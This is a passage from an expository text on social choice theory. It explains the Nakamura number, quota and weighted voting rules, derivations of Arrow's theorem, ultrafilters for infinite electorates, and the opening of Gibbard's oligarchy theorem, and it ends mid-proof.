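Quota rules can be described by a list of winning coalitions, but the pairwise majority decision described earlier, which counts only the voters who have a preference, can't. Suppose that in a committee of five, voter 1 prefers x to y and the others are indifferent. Then x beats y by one vote to none. If voters 2 and 3 come to prefer y, x loses by two to one, although the set of voters who prefer x is still {1}. The coalition {1} therefore can't be classified as either winning or not winning.

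John Ferejohn and Peter Fishburn made this point in 1979, in a passage that Andjiga and Moulen quote. To fix the problem, they described such a rule by pairs of coalitions, one for x and one against. If no voter is ever indifferent, the two kinds of majority vote give the same results and the ordinary test is enough. Otherwise the rule needs an extended test.

### The theorem and why small agendas are safe

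*Under a majority-type rule, the core is nonempty for every profile of acyclic preferences if and only if the agenda is finite and has fewer options than the Nakamura number.*

The theorem assumes very little about the voters. Their preferences need not be rankings, and they need not even be transitive.

An agenda of m options always has an unbeaten option if m is below the Nakamura number. To prove this, suppose that every option loses to some other. As in the earlier proof about maximal elements, moving repeatedly to an option that beats the current one leads to a cycle, here of at most m options. For each victory in the cycle, there is a winning coalition whose members all prefer the winner to the loser. There are at most m of these coalitions, which is fewer than the Nakamura number, so some voter belongs to all of them. That voter's preferences then form a cycle, which contradicts the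 assumption that each voter's preferences are acyclic.

The argument rules out every cycle, even one that leaves an option outside it unbeaten. The group's preference is therefore acyclic on every profile when there are fewer options than the Nakamura number, as Kumabe and Mihara also note. So if a rule guarantees the hiring committee an unbeaten candidate on the full shortlist, whatever the members' preferences, it still guarantees one after a candidate withdraws.

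A veto player makes the Nakamura number infinite, so every finite agenda has an unbeaten option. Nothing can beat an option that is maximal for the veto player, because every winning coalition must include that player.

### Building a profile that leaves nothing unbeaten

Proving the other half of the theorem requires finding, for every agenda that is too large, a profile of preferences that leaves no option unbeaten. Condorcet's cycle is the simplest example, and the general construction is similar.

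Let r be the Nakamura number, let L₁, …, Lᵣ be winning coalitions with no common member, and let x₁, …, xᵣ be options from the agenda. We want L₁ to make x₁ beat xᵣ, L₂ to make x₂ beat x₁, and so on, up to Lᵣ, which makes xᵣ beat xᵣ₋₁. These r preferences form a cycle, so no voter can hold them all, but no voter needs to because each is missing from at least one of the coalitions.

So each voter's ranking depends on the first coalition that lacks that voter, say Lₖ. The voter holds every preference in the cycle except the one assigned to Lₖ. Removing that preference breaks the cycle and leaves an ordinary ranking, with xₖ₋₁ at the top and xₖ at the bottom (if k = 1, the top option is xᵣ). Only voters outside Lₖ reject the preference assigned to Lₖ, so all its members hold it and the intended victory occurs. Every voter ranks any remaining options below these r, in the same order. Since every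 voter prefers x₁ to each of them, they lose too.

For five voters under majority rule, the construction gives this profile:

| Winning coalition | Preference assigned to it | Voters it is the first to lack | Their ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | b over a | 4 and 5 | a, c, b |
| {3, 4, 5} | c over b | 1 and 2 | b, a, c |
| {1, 2, 4} | a over c | 3 | c, b, a |

Voters 1, 2 and 3 prefer b to a, so b beats a. Voters 3, 4 and 5 prefer c to b, so c beats b. Voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 prefer a to c, so a beats c, with one more supporter than it needs. Each of the three options loses to another, so the core is empty. It stays empty if the agenda also contains d, which all five voters rank last.

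Every voter in this profile has a strict ranking, so requiring voters to submit rankings, with or without ties, doesn't let a rule handle even one more option. Ishikawa and Nakamura (1979), in *On the existence of the core of a characteristic function game*, point this out and build the failing profile directly from rankings. The result is a little surprising because acyclicity allows many preferences that aren't rankings, but combining rankings is enough to cause the failure.

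The theorem also requires a finite agenda. Kumabe and Mihara (2007) prove this in *Computability of simple games* with a profile in which all voters agree. Some of the options form an endless ascending sequence, like the whole numbers in the earlier example, and everyone prefers the first of these to any option outside the sequence. Every option then loses to another, even under a dictator, because the individual preferences have no maximal element. Kumabe and Mihara later showed that if each voter's preference has a maximal element, the size of the agenda is the only limit.

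### The quota formula

If any q of the n voters form a winning coalition, with q less than n, the Nakamura number is the smallest integer k for which k(n − q) is at least n. Each winning coalition lacks at most n − q voters. If k winning coalitions have no common member, each of the n voters is missing from at least one of them, so k(n − q) must be at least n. Conversely, if k(n − q) is at least n, the voters can be divided into k groups of at most n − q each. For each group, the voters outside it form a winning coalition, and no voter belongs to all k of these coalitions.

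The Nakamura number is therefore n/(n − q), rounded up to a whole number. Freixas and Kurz trace the formula to work by Ferejohn and David Grether in 1974 and by Bezalel Peleg in 1978. When q = n, every voter has a veto and the number is infinite.

| Rule | Voters a winning coalition can lack | n/(n − q) | Nakamura number | Largest safe agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 options |
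| 3 of 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 options |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 options |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 options |
| 9 of 15 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 options |
| 38 of 50 | 12 | 4.17 | 5 | 4 options |

The United Nations Security Council has a quota of nine votes out of fifteen, leaving aside the veto of its permanent members. Although this is well above half, it is no better than a bare majority at guaranteeing an unbeaten option.

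Rearranging the formula shows that a quota rule is safe for m options exactly when q is greater than n(m − 1)/m. The quota must be more than two thirds of the voters for three options, three quarters for four, and nine tenths for ten. In a body of fifteen with three options, a quota of ten is too low. If three blocs of five members rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each option loses to another by ten votes to five. A quota of eleven is safe. In a body of fifty, the lowest safe quota for four options is 38, because three quarters of fifty is 37.5.

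These quotas may leave several options unbeaten, and the group then needs some other way to choose among them. With a quota of 38, for example, an option with 37 supporters and 13 opponents doesn't beat its rival.

Packel (1980), in *Power structure and cardinality restrictions for Paretian social choice rules*, shows that a group can't avoid the limit by replacing pairwise votes with another method, as long as q voters keep the power to exclude an option. He considers procedures that select one or more options on every profile and may use any information in the rankings. They must never select an option y if all voters, or some q of them, prefer the same other option x. Such a procedure can handle at most (n − 1)/(n − q) options, rounded down, which is always one less than the Nakamura number. The limit is the same because the procedure may select only from the core, so it has nothing to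 select when the core is empty.

The quota can also vary from option to option. Such a rule isn't neutral, so no single list of winning coalitions describes it, but Ishikawa and Nakamura extend the theorem to cover it. Their condition for a finite agenda is that if one picks, for each option, any coalition strong enough to put that option in place, the chosen coalitions must always share a member. Suppose option x needs h(x) of the n votes to beat any other. The condition then reduces to Polishchuk's 1978 result that an unbeaten option always exists exactly when the sum of n − h(x) over all the options is less than n.

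A committee of five is choosing among two proposals and the status quo. If every option needs three votes, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and there may be no unbeaten option. If the committee raises the quota to four for the proposals but keeps it at three for a return to the status quo, the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and some option is always unbeaten.

### The exception with four voters

Ordinary majority rule has a Nakamura number of 3 in any group of three or more voters, except a group of four. If the number of voters n is odd, a majority can leave out up to (n − 1)/2 of them. Three majorities can then leave out up to 3(n − 1)/2 in total, which is at least n when n ≥ 3, so the three need not share a voter. If n is even, a majority can leave out at most n/2 − 1 voters, and three majorities at most 3n/2 − 3, which reaches n only when n ≥ 6. In a group of four, each majority leaves out at most one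 voter, so any three majorities share at least one voter.

In the earlier example, the five-member committee's cycle disappeared when member 5 was absent and three of the remaining four had to agree. Under this rule, four voters cannot produce a cycle of three options, however they rank them.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) explains why the usual three-bloc construction of a majority cycle fails with four voters. One bloc has two voters, so the preference that bloc rejects has only two supporters, which gives a tie instead of the victory the cycle needs. With a fourth option, each voter can be a separate bloc. If the voters' rankings are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc, then a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, each by three votes to one.

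The same paper also shows that with four voters and three options, the Borda count never passes over an option that beats all the others by majority, although it can in general. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, an option's score is the number of voters who prefer it to one rival plus the number who prefer it to the other. An option that beats both rivals therefore has at least 3 + 3 = 6 points, while a rival has at most 1 + 4 = 5.

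### Majority among the voters who have a preference

The four-voter exception disappears if indifferent voters don't count. Suppose three voters have Condorcet's rankings (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) and the fourth is indifferent among the options. If an option needs three votes to beat another, no option is beaten, because each preference in the cycle has only two supporters. If only voters with a preference count, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. It would therefore be wrong to apply the quota formula to this second rule and conclude that one of three options is always unbeaten.

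In *Positive Political Theory I*, a textbook on collective choice, Austen-Smith and Banks extend the Nakamura number to all neutral and monotonic rules, including this one. Andjiga and Moulen build on a theorem of Ferejohn and Fishburn to set out an extension for neutral rules in terms of pairs of coalitions. A pair (S, T) is winning if x beats y whenever exactly the voters in S prefer x, exactly those in T prefer y, and the rest are indifferent.

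The ordinary proof relies on finding a voter who supports every victory in a cycle. When ballots may contain ties, a voter who supports one victory in a cycle must oppose another, and a voter who opposes one must support another, because otherwise the voter's ranking would place an option above itself. A voter may also be indifferent throughout. The extended number is the smallest number of winning pairs that satisfy this condition for every voter. If voters may submit any ranking, including one with ties, an unbeaten option always exists exactly when there are fewer options than the extended number.

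Under majority rule among voters with a preference, a pair is winning if it has more supporters than opponents. Two winning pairs can never meet the condition, because x and y can't each beat the other. Three winning pairs can if there are at least three voters, for example when three voters have Condorcet's rankings and everyone else is indifferent. The extended number is therefore 3 in every group of three or more, including a group of four, so the rule guarantees an unbeaten option only when there are at most two options.

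The two-voter case is special because x beats y only if at least one voter prefers x and neither prefers y. No cycle can therefore arise, and the extended number is infinite.

If voters are never indifferent, the four-voter exception returns, and Andjiga and Moulen define a separate number for that case. Whether ballots allow ties can therefore matter for a neutral rule of this wider kind, though it never matters for a rule fully described by its winning coalitions.

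### Bounds for rules that treat voters unequally

When voters have unequal power, the quota formula no longer applies, but a few facts about the winning coalitions already narrow the range.

If no voter has a veto, each voter is missing from some winning coalition. Taking one such coalition for each voter gives at most n coalitions with no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most n.

A small winning coalition lowers this upper bound. Let S be a winning coalition with s members, and again suppose that nobody has a veto. For each member of S, add a winning coalition that lacks that member. Together with S, these make at most s + 1 coalitions with no common member, so the Nakamura number is at most s + 1. Kumabe and Mihara credit this bound to Nakamura. For example, if two shareholders of a company can together carry a decision and no shareholder has a veto, the number is at most 3,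 and the rule isn't safe for three options, however many other shareholders there are.

If the smallest winning coalition has s of the n voters, every winning coalition leaves out at most n − s voters, so the Nakamura number is at least n/(n − s). With five voters, no voter with a veto and a smallest winning coalition of three, the Nakamura number must be 3 or 4.

Freixas and Kurz show that only one kind of rule reaches the maximum Nakamura number of n, the quota rule that requires all voters but one. Because of the bound of s + 1, a Nakamura number of n requires every winning coalition to have at least n − 1 members. Since nobody has a veto, each voter is missing from some winning coalition, which must then consist of everyone else. So every coalition of n − 1 voters wins. A committee of five that wants no vetoes can therefore guarantee an unbeaten option among four only by requiring four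 votes, and no rule without vetoes lets it guarantee one among five.

There is also a conflict between handling many options and settling every contest. Freixas and Kurz list these facts about rules without a veto player:

- If the rule is not proper, its Nakamura number is 2.
- If the rule is both proper and strong, its Nakamura number is 3.

If a rule is not proper, some coalition and its complement both win, so the Nakamura number is 2. Now suppose the rule is proper and strong, and no voter has a veto. A minimal winning coalition then has at least two members, because a voter who could win alone under a proper rule would have a veto. If the coalition is split into two nonempty parts, P and Q, each part loses by itself, so by strength everyone outside P forms a winning coalition, and so does everyone outside Q. These two coalitions and the original one have no common member, so the number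 is at most 3. It can't be 2 because the rule is proper, so it is exactly 3.

So a rule without a veto player can guarantee an unbeaten option among three only if it leaves some contests undecided even when every voter has a preference. The group can't avoid this by changing the weights or seats.

With infinitely many voters, as in models that include all future generations, the upper bound of n doesn't help, but the bound from the smallest winning coalition is still useful. Suppose a coalition wins whenever it contains all but finitely many voters. Nobody has a veto, yet any finite number of winning coalitions have members in common, so the Nakamura number is infinite. Kumabe and Mihara prove that no algorithm can apply this rule. Any rule that an algorithm can apply has a winning coalition with finitely many members, so its Nakamura number is finite unless somebody has a veto.

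### Weighted votes

Company meetings and some councils give voters different weights. Suppose a coalition wins if its total weight is at least q, and let W be the total weight of all voters. The voters outside a winning coalition then have a combined weight of at most W − q.

Finding the Nakamura number is then the problem of packing all the voters into as few boxes as possible, where each box can hold a weight of at most W − q. Each box contains the voters missing from one winning coalition, so when every voter is in a box, the coalitions have no common member. Freixas and Kurz point out the link with the cutting-stock problem in industry, which is to cut ordered lengths from as few standard rolls or bars as possible.

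The Nakamura number also has a lower and an upper bound. The boxes must hold a total weight of W, so the number is at least W/(W − q), rounded up. For the upper bound, suppose the weights are whole numbers and the largest is w. A box filled until the next voter doesn't fit holds at least W − q − w + 1, so the number is at most W/(W − q − w + 1), rounded up, as long as the divisor is positive. If all weights are 1, the two bounds are equal and give the quota formula.

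The bounds can also be far apart. In one of the paper's examples, ten voters have weight 9, four have weight 2 and two have weight 1. The total is 100 and the quota is 90, so each box holds a weight of 10. The bounds are 10 and 50, and the Nakamura number is 11. No box can hold two voters of weight 9, so these voters take up ten boxes, each with room for a weight of 1. The voters of weight 1 fit in that space, but the four of weight 2 need an eleventh box.

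The lower bound is the useful one for a group that wants a guarantee, since any agenda with fewer options than the bound has an unbeaten option. But the bound depends on how the rule is written. If three voters have one vote each and two must agree, a quota of 2 gives a bound of 3, while a quota of 1.5 describes the same rule but gives a bound of only 2. It is therefore worth raising the quota to the smallest weight of any winning coalition before applying the formula.

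Computing the exact number is hard in general. Freixas and Kurz prove that even deciding whether it equals 2 is NP-hard, so a method that always did this quickly could also be used to solve quickly a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Their proof sets the quota at half the total weight. The number is then 2 exactly when the voters can be divided into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided equally is a standard hard problem. For example, with a quota of 7, the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 divide into 5 + 2 and 4 + 3, so the number is 2. The weights 5, 5, 3, 1 have no equal division, and the number is 3.

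A quota above half the total weight rules out a Nakamura number of 2 but doesn't remove the difficulty. If the quota is two thirds, the number is 3 exactly when the voters can be split into three groups of equal total weight.

The Nakamura number is hard to compute in general, but this is not an obstacle for a small committee. Freixas and Kurz use an integer program, a standard form for optimization software, to find the smallest number of winning coalitions such that no voter belongs to all of them. If many voters are interchangeable, the program only needs the number of voters of each type in a coalition. With weights 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and a quota of 4, there are fourteen minimal winning coalitions but only three kinds: both heavy voters, one heavy and two light, or all four light. The two heavy voters form one winning coalition and the four light voters form another. These have no voter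 in common, so the Nakamura number is 2.

Shortcuts are riskier, because a poor packing makes the rule look safer than it is. Suppose ten voters have weight 5, thirty have weight 2, and the quota is 99 out of 110, so each box holds at most 11. Packing the heaviest voters first puts two voters of weight 5 in each of five boxes and five voters of weight 2 in each of six more. This uses eleven boxes, which makes ten options seem safe. But putting one voter of weight 5 and three of weight 2 in each box uses only ten boxes, so the rule can fail with ten options.

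The Nakamura number is often easier to find for large electorates. Freixas and Kurz show that if enough voters of weight 1 join while the quota stays at the same fraction of the total, the lower bound becomes exact, because the small voters fill the gaps the large ones leave. Suppose three shareholders have 10, 5 and 5 votes, sixty others have one vote each, and a decision takes three quarters of the 80 votes, so that a box holds 20 votes. The three large shareholders fill one box and the sixty small ones fill three more. The Nakamura number is therefore 4, and with three options there is always an unbeaten one.

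## Deriving Arrow's theorem from the result on unbeaten options

Nakamura's theorem, which is about unbeaten options, can supply the last part of a proof of Arrow's theorem, which is about rankings. To apply it, one treats the decisive coalitions as the winning coalitions of a simple game and looks for three of them with no common member.

### From decisive coalitions to a cycle

If a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except possibly non-dictatorship, its decisive coalitions are the winning coalitions of a monotonic, proper and strong simple game. This follows from weak Pareto and the earlier steps on expansion and complements.

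The game has a majority-type rule under which x beats y when all members of some decisive coalition prefer x to y. The group then prefers x to y under the original rule as well. The converse can fail when voters are indifferent. For example, if the original rule follows voter 1's ranking and uses voter 2's to break ties, the group prefers x to y when voter 1 is indifferent between them and voter 2 prefers x, although voter 2 is not decisive. The proof needs only that a cycle under the game's rule is also a cycle in the group's preference.

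If the game has a veto player, that player is a dictator, because the game is strong.

If nobody has a veto, the Nakamura number is 3, because the game is proper and strong. When a minimal winning coalition is divided into two nonempty parts, the coalition itself, everyone outside the first part, and everyone outside the second part are three winning coalitions with no common member. Nakamura's construction then gives a profile on which three options form a cycle. The group's preference contains the same cycle, so it is not a ranking. A rule that always produces a ranking must therefore have a veto player in its game, and that player is Arrow's dictator.

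Other triples of coalitions work too. Kumabe and Mihara use two different minimal winning coalitions and the coalition of everyone outside their overlap. The overlap loses because it is strictly contained in a minimal winning coalition, so its complement wins.

This proof of Arrow's theorem needs more than Nakamura's theorem, which covers only rules defined by a list of winning coalitions. Arrow's conditions seem to allow a coalition to be powerful on one pair of options and powerless on another. The expansion step rules this out, and the complement step shows that the game is strong. The rest of the proof needs only acyclicity on three options.

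### A committee whose chair has two votes

Voter 1 chairs a committee of four and has two votes, while voters 2, 3 and 4 have one each. A decision requires three of the five votes. The minimal winning coalitions are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, so nobody has a veto. Either a coalition or its complement has at least three votes, but never both, so the game is proper and strong.

Split the minimal winning coalition {1, 2} into its two members. Everyone except voter 2 gives {1, 3, 4}, which has four votes, and everyone except the chair gives {2, 3, 4}, which has three. Now let {1, 2} prefer A to B, {1, 3, 4} prefer B to C, and {2, 3, 4} prefer C to A. Each voter belongs to exactly two of these coalitions, which fixes the rankings:

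- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: C, A, B
- Voters 3 and 4: B, C, A

A beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two.

When no voter is indifferent, the chair's second vote has the same effect as a casting vote. It decides two-to-two splits among the four members in favor of the chair's side, where otherwise there would be no decision, and it changes no other result. The table compares some variants of the rule on the same four ballots.

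| Votes of members 1, 2, 3, 4 | Votes needed | Strong? | Veto player | What beats what | Unbeaten options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | Yes | None | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | None |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | No | None | B beats C, C beats A | B |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | No | Chair | B beats C | A and B |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Yes | Chair | A beats B and C, B beats C | A |

When each member has one vote, the committee has a Nakamura number of 4, so there is always an unbeaten option among three. Adding a casting vote to avoid deadlock removes this guarantee. The rule in the last row, which makes the chair a dictator, is the only one in the table that ranks the three options on every profile.

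### Ties are necessary but not sufficient

By the earlier result on strong games, a rule without a veto player can handle three or more options only if some coalition and its complement both lose. Kumabe and Mihara confirm this in a survey of simple games, which they sort into sixteen classes by whether a game is monotonic, is proper, is strong and has a veto player. Only two classes allow a finite Nakamura number above 3, and the games in both are proper but not strong. The two classes differ only in whether their games are monotonic.

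Dropping monotonicity doesn't raise the Nakamura number of a strong game. Suppose a coalition wins but a larger one containing it loses. Because the game is strong, the complement of the larger coalition wins. This complement has no member in common with the smaller coalition, which also wins, so the Nakamura number is only 2.

A group that accepts ties can make the Nakamura number as large as it likes. Kumabe and Mihara divide the voters into k blocs, with k at least 3, and let a coalition win if it contains all the members of at least k − 1 blocs. Each winning coalition can lack members from only one bloc, so it takes k of them to leave out somebody from every bloc, and the Nakamura number is k. With five blocs of two voters each, for example, there is always an unbeaten option among four, but any two dissenters from different blocs can block a change.

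Allowing ties does not by itself guarantee an unbeaten option. Suppose a legislature has two chambers, each with an odd number of members, at least three, and a change requires a majority in both. If a coalition has a majority in only one chamber, its complement has a majority only in the other, so both lose and the game is not strong. Kumabe and Mihara show that the Nakamura number of such a game is the larger of the two chambers' numbers. Both are 3 here, so an unbeaten option is still not guaranteed when there are three options. For example, if both chambers have a Condorcet cycle in the same direction, every option loses to another in both.

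### An unbeaten option is not yet a ranking

A rule that avoids cycles by allowing ties still violates Arrow's requirement that the social ranking, including ties, be transitive. In the profile from the complement step, the members of S rank the options x, y, z and everyone else ranks them y, z, x. If S and its complement both lose, x ties with both y and z, although y beats z.

So every proper majority-type rule without a dictator fails to rank three options on some profile. If the game is strong, some profile produces a cycle. If it is not strong, the ties on some profile are not transitive.

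A larger Nakamura number does not make a rule any more able to produce a ranking. If 99 of 100 voters must agree for one option to beat another, the Nakamura number is 100, and there is always an unbeaten option among up to 99 options. Yet the rule can't rank even three options when 98 voters submit A, B, C and two submit B, C, A. A ties with both B and C, because its 98 votes are one too few, but B beats C unanimously.

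### Wilson's game and Holliday and Pacuit's axioms

Wilson (1972) proposed a game-theoretic reading of Arrow's theorem in *The game-theoretic structure of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, seven years before Nakamura's result. This reading starts from the power of coalitions, and the question is which distributions of power are compatible with a consistent group preference.

Holliday and Pacuit take up the same question in *Arrow's Decisive Coalitions* without assuming that one list of coalitions applies to every pair. They keep a separate list for each ordered pair of options, consisting of the coalitions that are decisive for the first over the second. Their representation theorem identifies the collections of lists that can come from a rule with unrestricted domain, independence and a group ranking. Apart from a convention about comparing an option with itself, three conditions are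 necessary and sufficient:

- If a coalition is decisive for x over y, so is any coalition that contains it.
- If a coalition is decisive for x over y, no coalition without a member in common with it is decisive for y over x.
- Suppose A is decisive for x over y, every member of A belongs to B or C, and everyone in both B and C belongs to A. Then B is decisive for x over z or C is decisive for z over y.

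The last condition is the counterpart of negative transitivity. To prove it, suppose B is not decisive for x over z. Then on some profile all members of B prefer x to z but the group does not. Take any second profile on which all members of C prefer z to y. Form a third profile by copying each voter's comparison of x and z from the first and of z and y from the second, and let every member of A prefer x to y. This is consistent with the copied comparisons, because each member of A belongs to B or C and so prefers x to z or z to y. On the third profile, the group prefers x to y because A is decisive, but by independence it does not prefer x to z. By negative transitivity, it therefore prefers z to y. By independence, it also prefers z to y on the second profile. Since that could be any profile on which all members of C prefer z to y, C is decisive for z over y.

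With suitable choices of A, B and C, this one condition yields all three steps of the earlier proof of Arrow's theorem.

| Step | A | B | C | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | S | S | Nobody | S is decisive for x over z |
| One side or the other | All voters | S | Everyone outside S | S is decisive for x over z, or its complement for z over y |
| Common part | S | Voters in both S and T | Everyone outside T | The voters in both are decisive for x over z |

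The derivation uses weak Pareto only as the assumption that the whole electorate is decisive. In the first row, this assumption prevents the empty coalition from being decisive, so the condition leaves only S. In the last row, T is decisive, so the voters outside T can't be.

Holliday and Pacuit also turn these conditions into a formal logic. It derives exactly the statements in its language about decisive coalitions that hold for all such rules. An algorithm can check whether a given statement is one of them. The approach through Nakamura's theorem is less general, but it has the practical advantage of producing the ballots on which a particular rule fails.

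### Infinitely many voters

The derivation from Nakamura's theorem needs a finite electorate only to ensure that a minimal winning coalition exists. With finitely many voters, removing members from a winning coalition for as long as it still wins eventually leaves a minimal one, but with infinitely many the removals might never end. Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that a voting rule for an infinite electorate can satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions without a dictator.

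Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, explained the result by showing that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter is a list of coalitions with these properties:

- The empty coalition is not on the list.
- Any coalition that contains a listed coalition is also on the list.
- The voters who belong to both of two listed coalitions form a listed coalition.
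- Of any coalition and its complement, at least one is on the list.

The steps of the earlier proof establish these properties for electorates of any size. Conversely, every ultrafilter is the list of decisive coalitions for some rule that produces a group ranking and satisfies weak Pareto and independence. Bossert and Suzumura credit this result to Bengt Hansson, who published it in 1976.

For a finite electorate, Arrow's theorem follows from repeatedly dividing a listed coalition. If a listed coalition splits into two parts, one of the parts is on the list. To see why, suppose the first part is not. Then everyone outside it forms a listed coalition, and the voters this coalition shares with the original one are exactly the second part, so the second part is on the list. In an electorate of eight, three halvings lead to a single voter, who is the dictator.

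In an infinite electorate, the halving can go on forever. An ultrafilter is free if it contains no single-voter coalition. A free ultrafilter contains no finite coalition, since repeatedly dividing one would eventually lead to a single voter. It therefore contains every coalition that lacks only finitely many voters. It also contains either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters, but not both, and exactly one side of every other division of the electorate into two infinite coalitions. The earlier rule, under which a coalition wins if it contains all but finitely many voters, makes neither side of such a division winning.

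Nakamura's obstacle does not arise because any finite number of winning coalitions have members in common. The Nakamura number is therefore infinite, even though the game is strong and nobody has a veto. The derivation also has no minimal winning coalition to start from. If one member leaves a winning coalition, the remaining members still win, because they are the intersection of two winning coalitions, the original one and the one containing everyone except the departing member.

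Arrow's impossibility no longer holds either. Let the group prefer x to y when the voters who prefer x to y form a listed coalition. Suppose the group prefers x to y, and let z be a third option. Everyone who prefers x to y also prefers x to z or z to y. So the coalition that prefers x to z and the coalition that prefers z to y together contain a listed coalition, and by the division argument at least one of them is listed. The group therefore prefers x to z or z to y, as negative transitivity requires. The group preference is asymmetric because a coalition and its complement can't both be listed. The rule also satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and it ranks any number of options.

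### How small a coalition can decide

Kirman and Sondermann's term "invisible dictators" refers to an unattractive feature of these rules. Mihara (1999) explains in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* that arbitrarily small coalitions can impose their preferences, although each is infinite. Suppose the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and sorted by the last three digits. This gives a thousand groups, and by repeated division exactly one of them is decisive. If it is the group whose numbers end in 417, the group preference follows these voters whenever they agree, even if everyone else disagrees. Sorting by the last six digits gives a decisive group that contains one voter in a million, and using more digits can make that share as small as we like.

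The rules also don't treat voters equally. Kumabe and Mihara note that the result under a free ultrafilter stays the same if finitely many voters exchange ballots. But if every even-numbered voter swaps ballots with the next odd-numbered one, the coalition supporting an option can change from winning to losing. *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras* (Mihara 1997) proves that full equality among infinitely many voters conflicts with weak Pareto and independence whenever the set of admissible profiles is moderately rich.

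An infinite electorate can represent a finite number of people. Mihara (1997), in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, imagines a regulator who consults a few experts about a new medicine whose benefits and costs are still uncertain. Each expert ranks the possible policies for each of infinitely many states of the world, and the rule counts every pair of an expert and a state as a separate voter. The later paper uses this interpretation to defend the small decisive coalitions, since a rule that ignores most voters may only be ignoring unlikely states.

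However, the division argument weakens this defence. There are finitely many experts, so if the voters are sorted by expert, one expert's voters form a decisive coalition. Whenever that expert prefers one policy to another in every state, the group does too, whatever the other experts think. That expert is therefore very close to being a dictator, even though no voter in the technical sense is one.

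### Why no algorithm can apply these rules

Mihara objects to Fishburn's solution mainly because nobody could carry it out. In Mihara's model, an authority considers only coalitions whose membership an algorithm can decide. For a given pair of options, it receives three such algorithms, which identify the voters who prefer the first option, those who prefer the second and those who are indifferent. Mihara requires that, for each pair, some procedure can determine the group's preference from these algorithms. This requirement is weak because the procedure may differ from pair to pair. Even so, any rule that meets it along with weak Pareto, independence and the ranking condition has a dictator.

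A simplified version of an argument by Kumabe and Mihara shows that no algorithm can determine which coalitions win under a free ultrafilter. Suppose one could. Take any computer program, and let voter number u belong to a coalition exactly when the program is still running after u steps. We can check whether voter u belongs by running the program for u steps. The coalition contains everyone and wins if the program never stops, but it is finite and loses if the program stops. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

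Kumabe and Mihara show that if an algorithm can decide which coalitions win in a simple game, then whether a coalition wins depends on only finitely many voters, though the number can vary by coalition. Every winning coalition then contains a finite winning coalition, and so a minimal one, which restores the missing step in the derivation. If such a game is monotonic, proper and strong and has no veto player, its Nakamura number is again 3, and Condorcet's cycle is possible again. Kumabe and Mihara therefore call ultrafilters an impractical way out of Arrow's theorem. With fixed, finite sets of voters and options, computability is not a problem, because a finite table can list the result for every profile.

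Logicians have studied how nonconstructive the solution is. According to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), Arrow's theorem is provable in a weak system that corresponds roughly to computable mathematics. Fishburn's result for countable electorates needs a stronger axiom, the same one that the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem of analysis requires. If every set of voters counts as a coalition, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice are not enough to prove that a free ultrafilter exists.

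Mihara defined a particular non-dictatorial rule by restricting the coalitions to those whose membership an algorithm can decide. The definition goes through these coalitions in a fixed order and accepts each one if infinitely many voters belong both to it and to every coalition accepted so far. If the coalition of even-numbered voters comes first, it is accepted and the coalition of odd-numbered voters is rejected, while putting the odd-numbered voters first reverses this result.

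Applying the rule requires an oracle, a hypothetical device that always gives the right answer to a question no algorithm can settle. This oracle must decide whether a program that lists numbers will list only finitely many, which is harder than deciding whether a program stops. Mihara warns that the result does not show that the rule is computable in the ordinary sense.

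## Asking for less than a full ranking: oligarchies and vetoes

A group may need more than an unbeaten option but less than a full ranking. It can require its strict preference to be transitive, even if its ties are not, or merely acyclic. Both requirements are compatible with unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and the absence of a dictator, but they tend to give some voters the power to block everyone else.

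Transitive strict preference is the more useful of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Plott's 1973 work implies that it is enough for path independence, meaning that a group can choose from small batches of options and then among the winners without the grouping affecting the result. In 1969, Amartya Sen found a rule that combines transitive strict preference with Arrow's other conditions, but he noted that people would not generally find the rule attractive.

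### Gibbard's oligarchy theorem

Allan Gibbard showed that every such rule has the same defect, which is that it creates an oligarchy. An oligarchy is a group that can impose any strict preference all its members share, and in which each member can block any strict social preference opposite to his or her own. Gibbard wrote his paper for a Harvard seminar that Arrow, John Rawls and Sen taught in 1968–69 (Weymark 2014, *An Introduction to Allan Gibbard's Harvard Seminar Paper*).

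*Suppose there are at least three options and finitely many voters. If a rule satisfies unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, and the group's strict preference is always transitive, then there is exactly one oligarchy.*

The following proof comes from *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984). The expansion step of Arrow's proof still holds because it needs only transitive strict preference. By weak Pareto the whole electorate is decisive, so some decisive coalition G contains no smaller decisive coalition. Since G is decisive, it can impose any strict preference its members share, and it remains to show that each member has a veto.

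Suppose a member of G prefers x to y on some profile, but the group prefers y to x. Insert a third option w into the rankings without changing how anyone compares x and y:

- Members of G who prefer x to y put w between them.
- The other members of G put w below both.
- Voters outside G put w above both.

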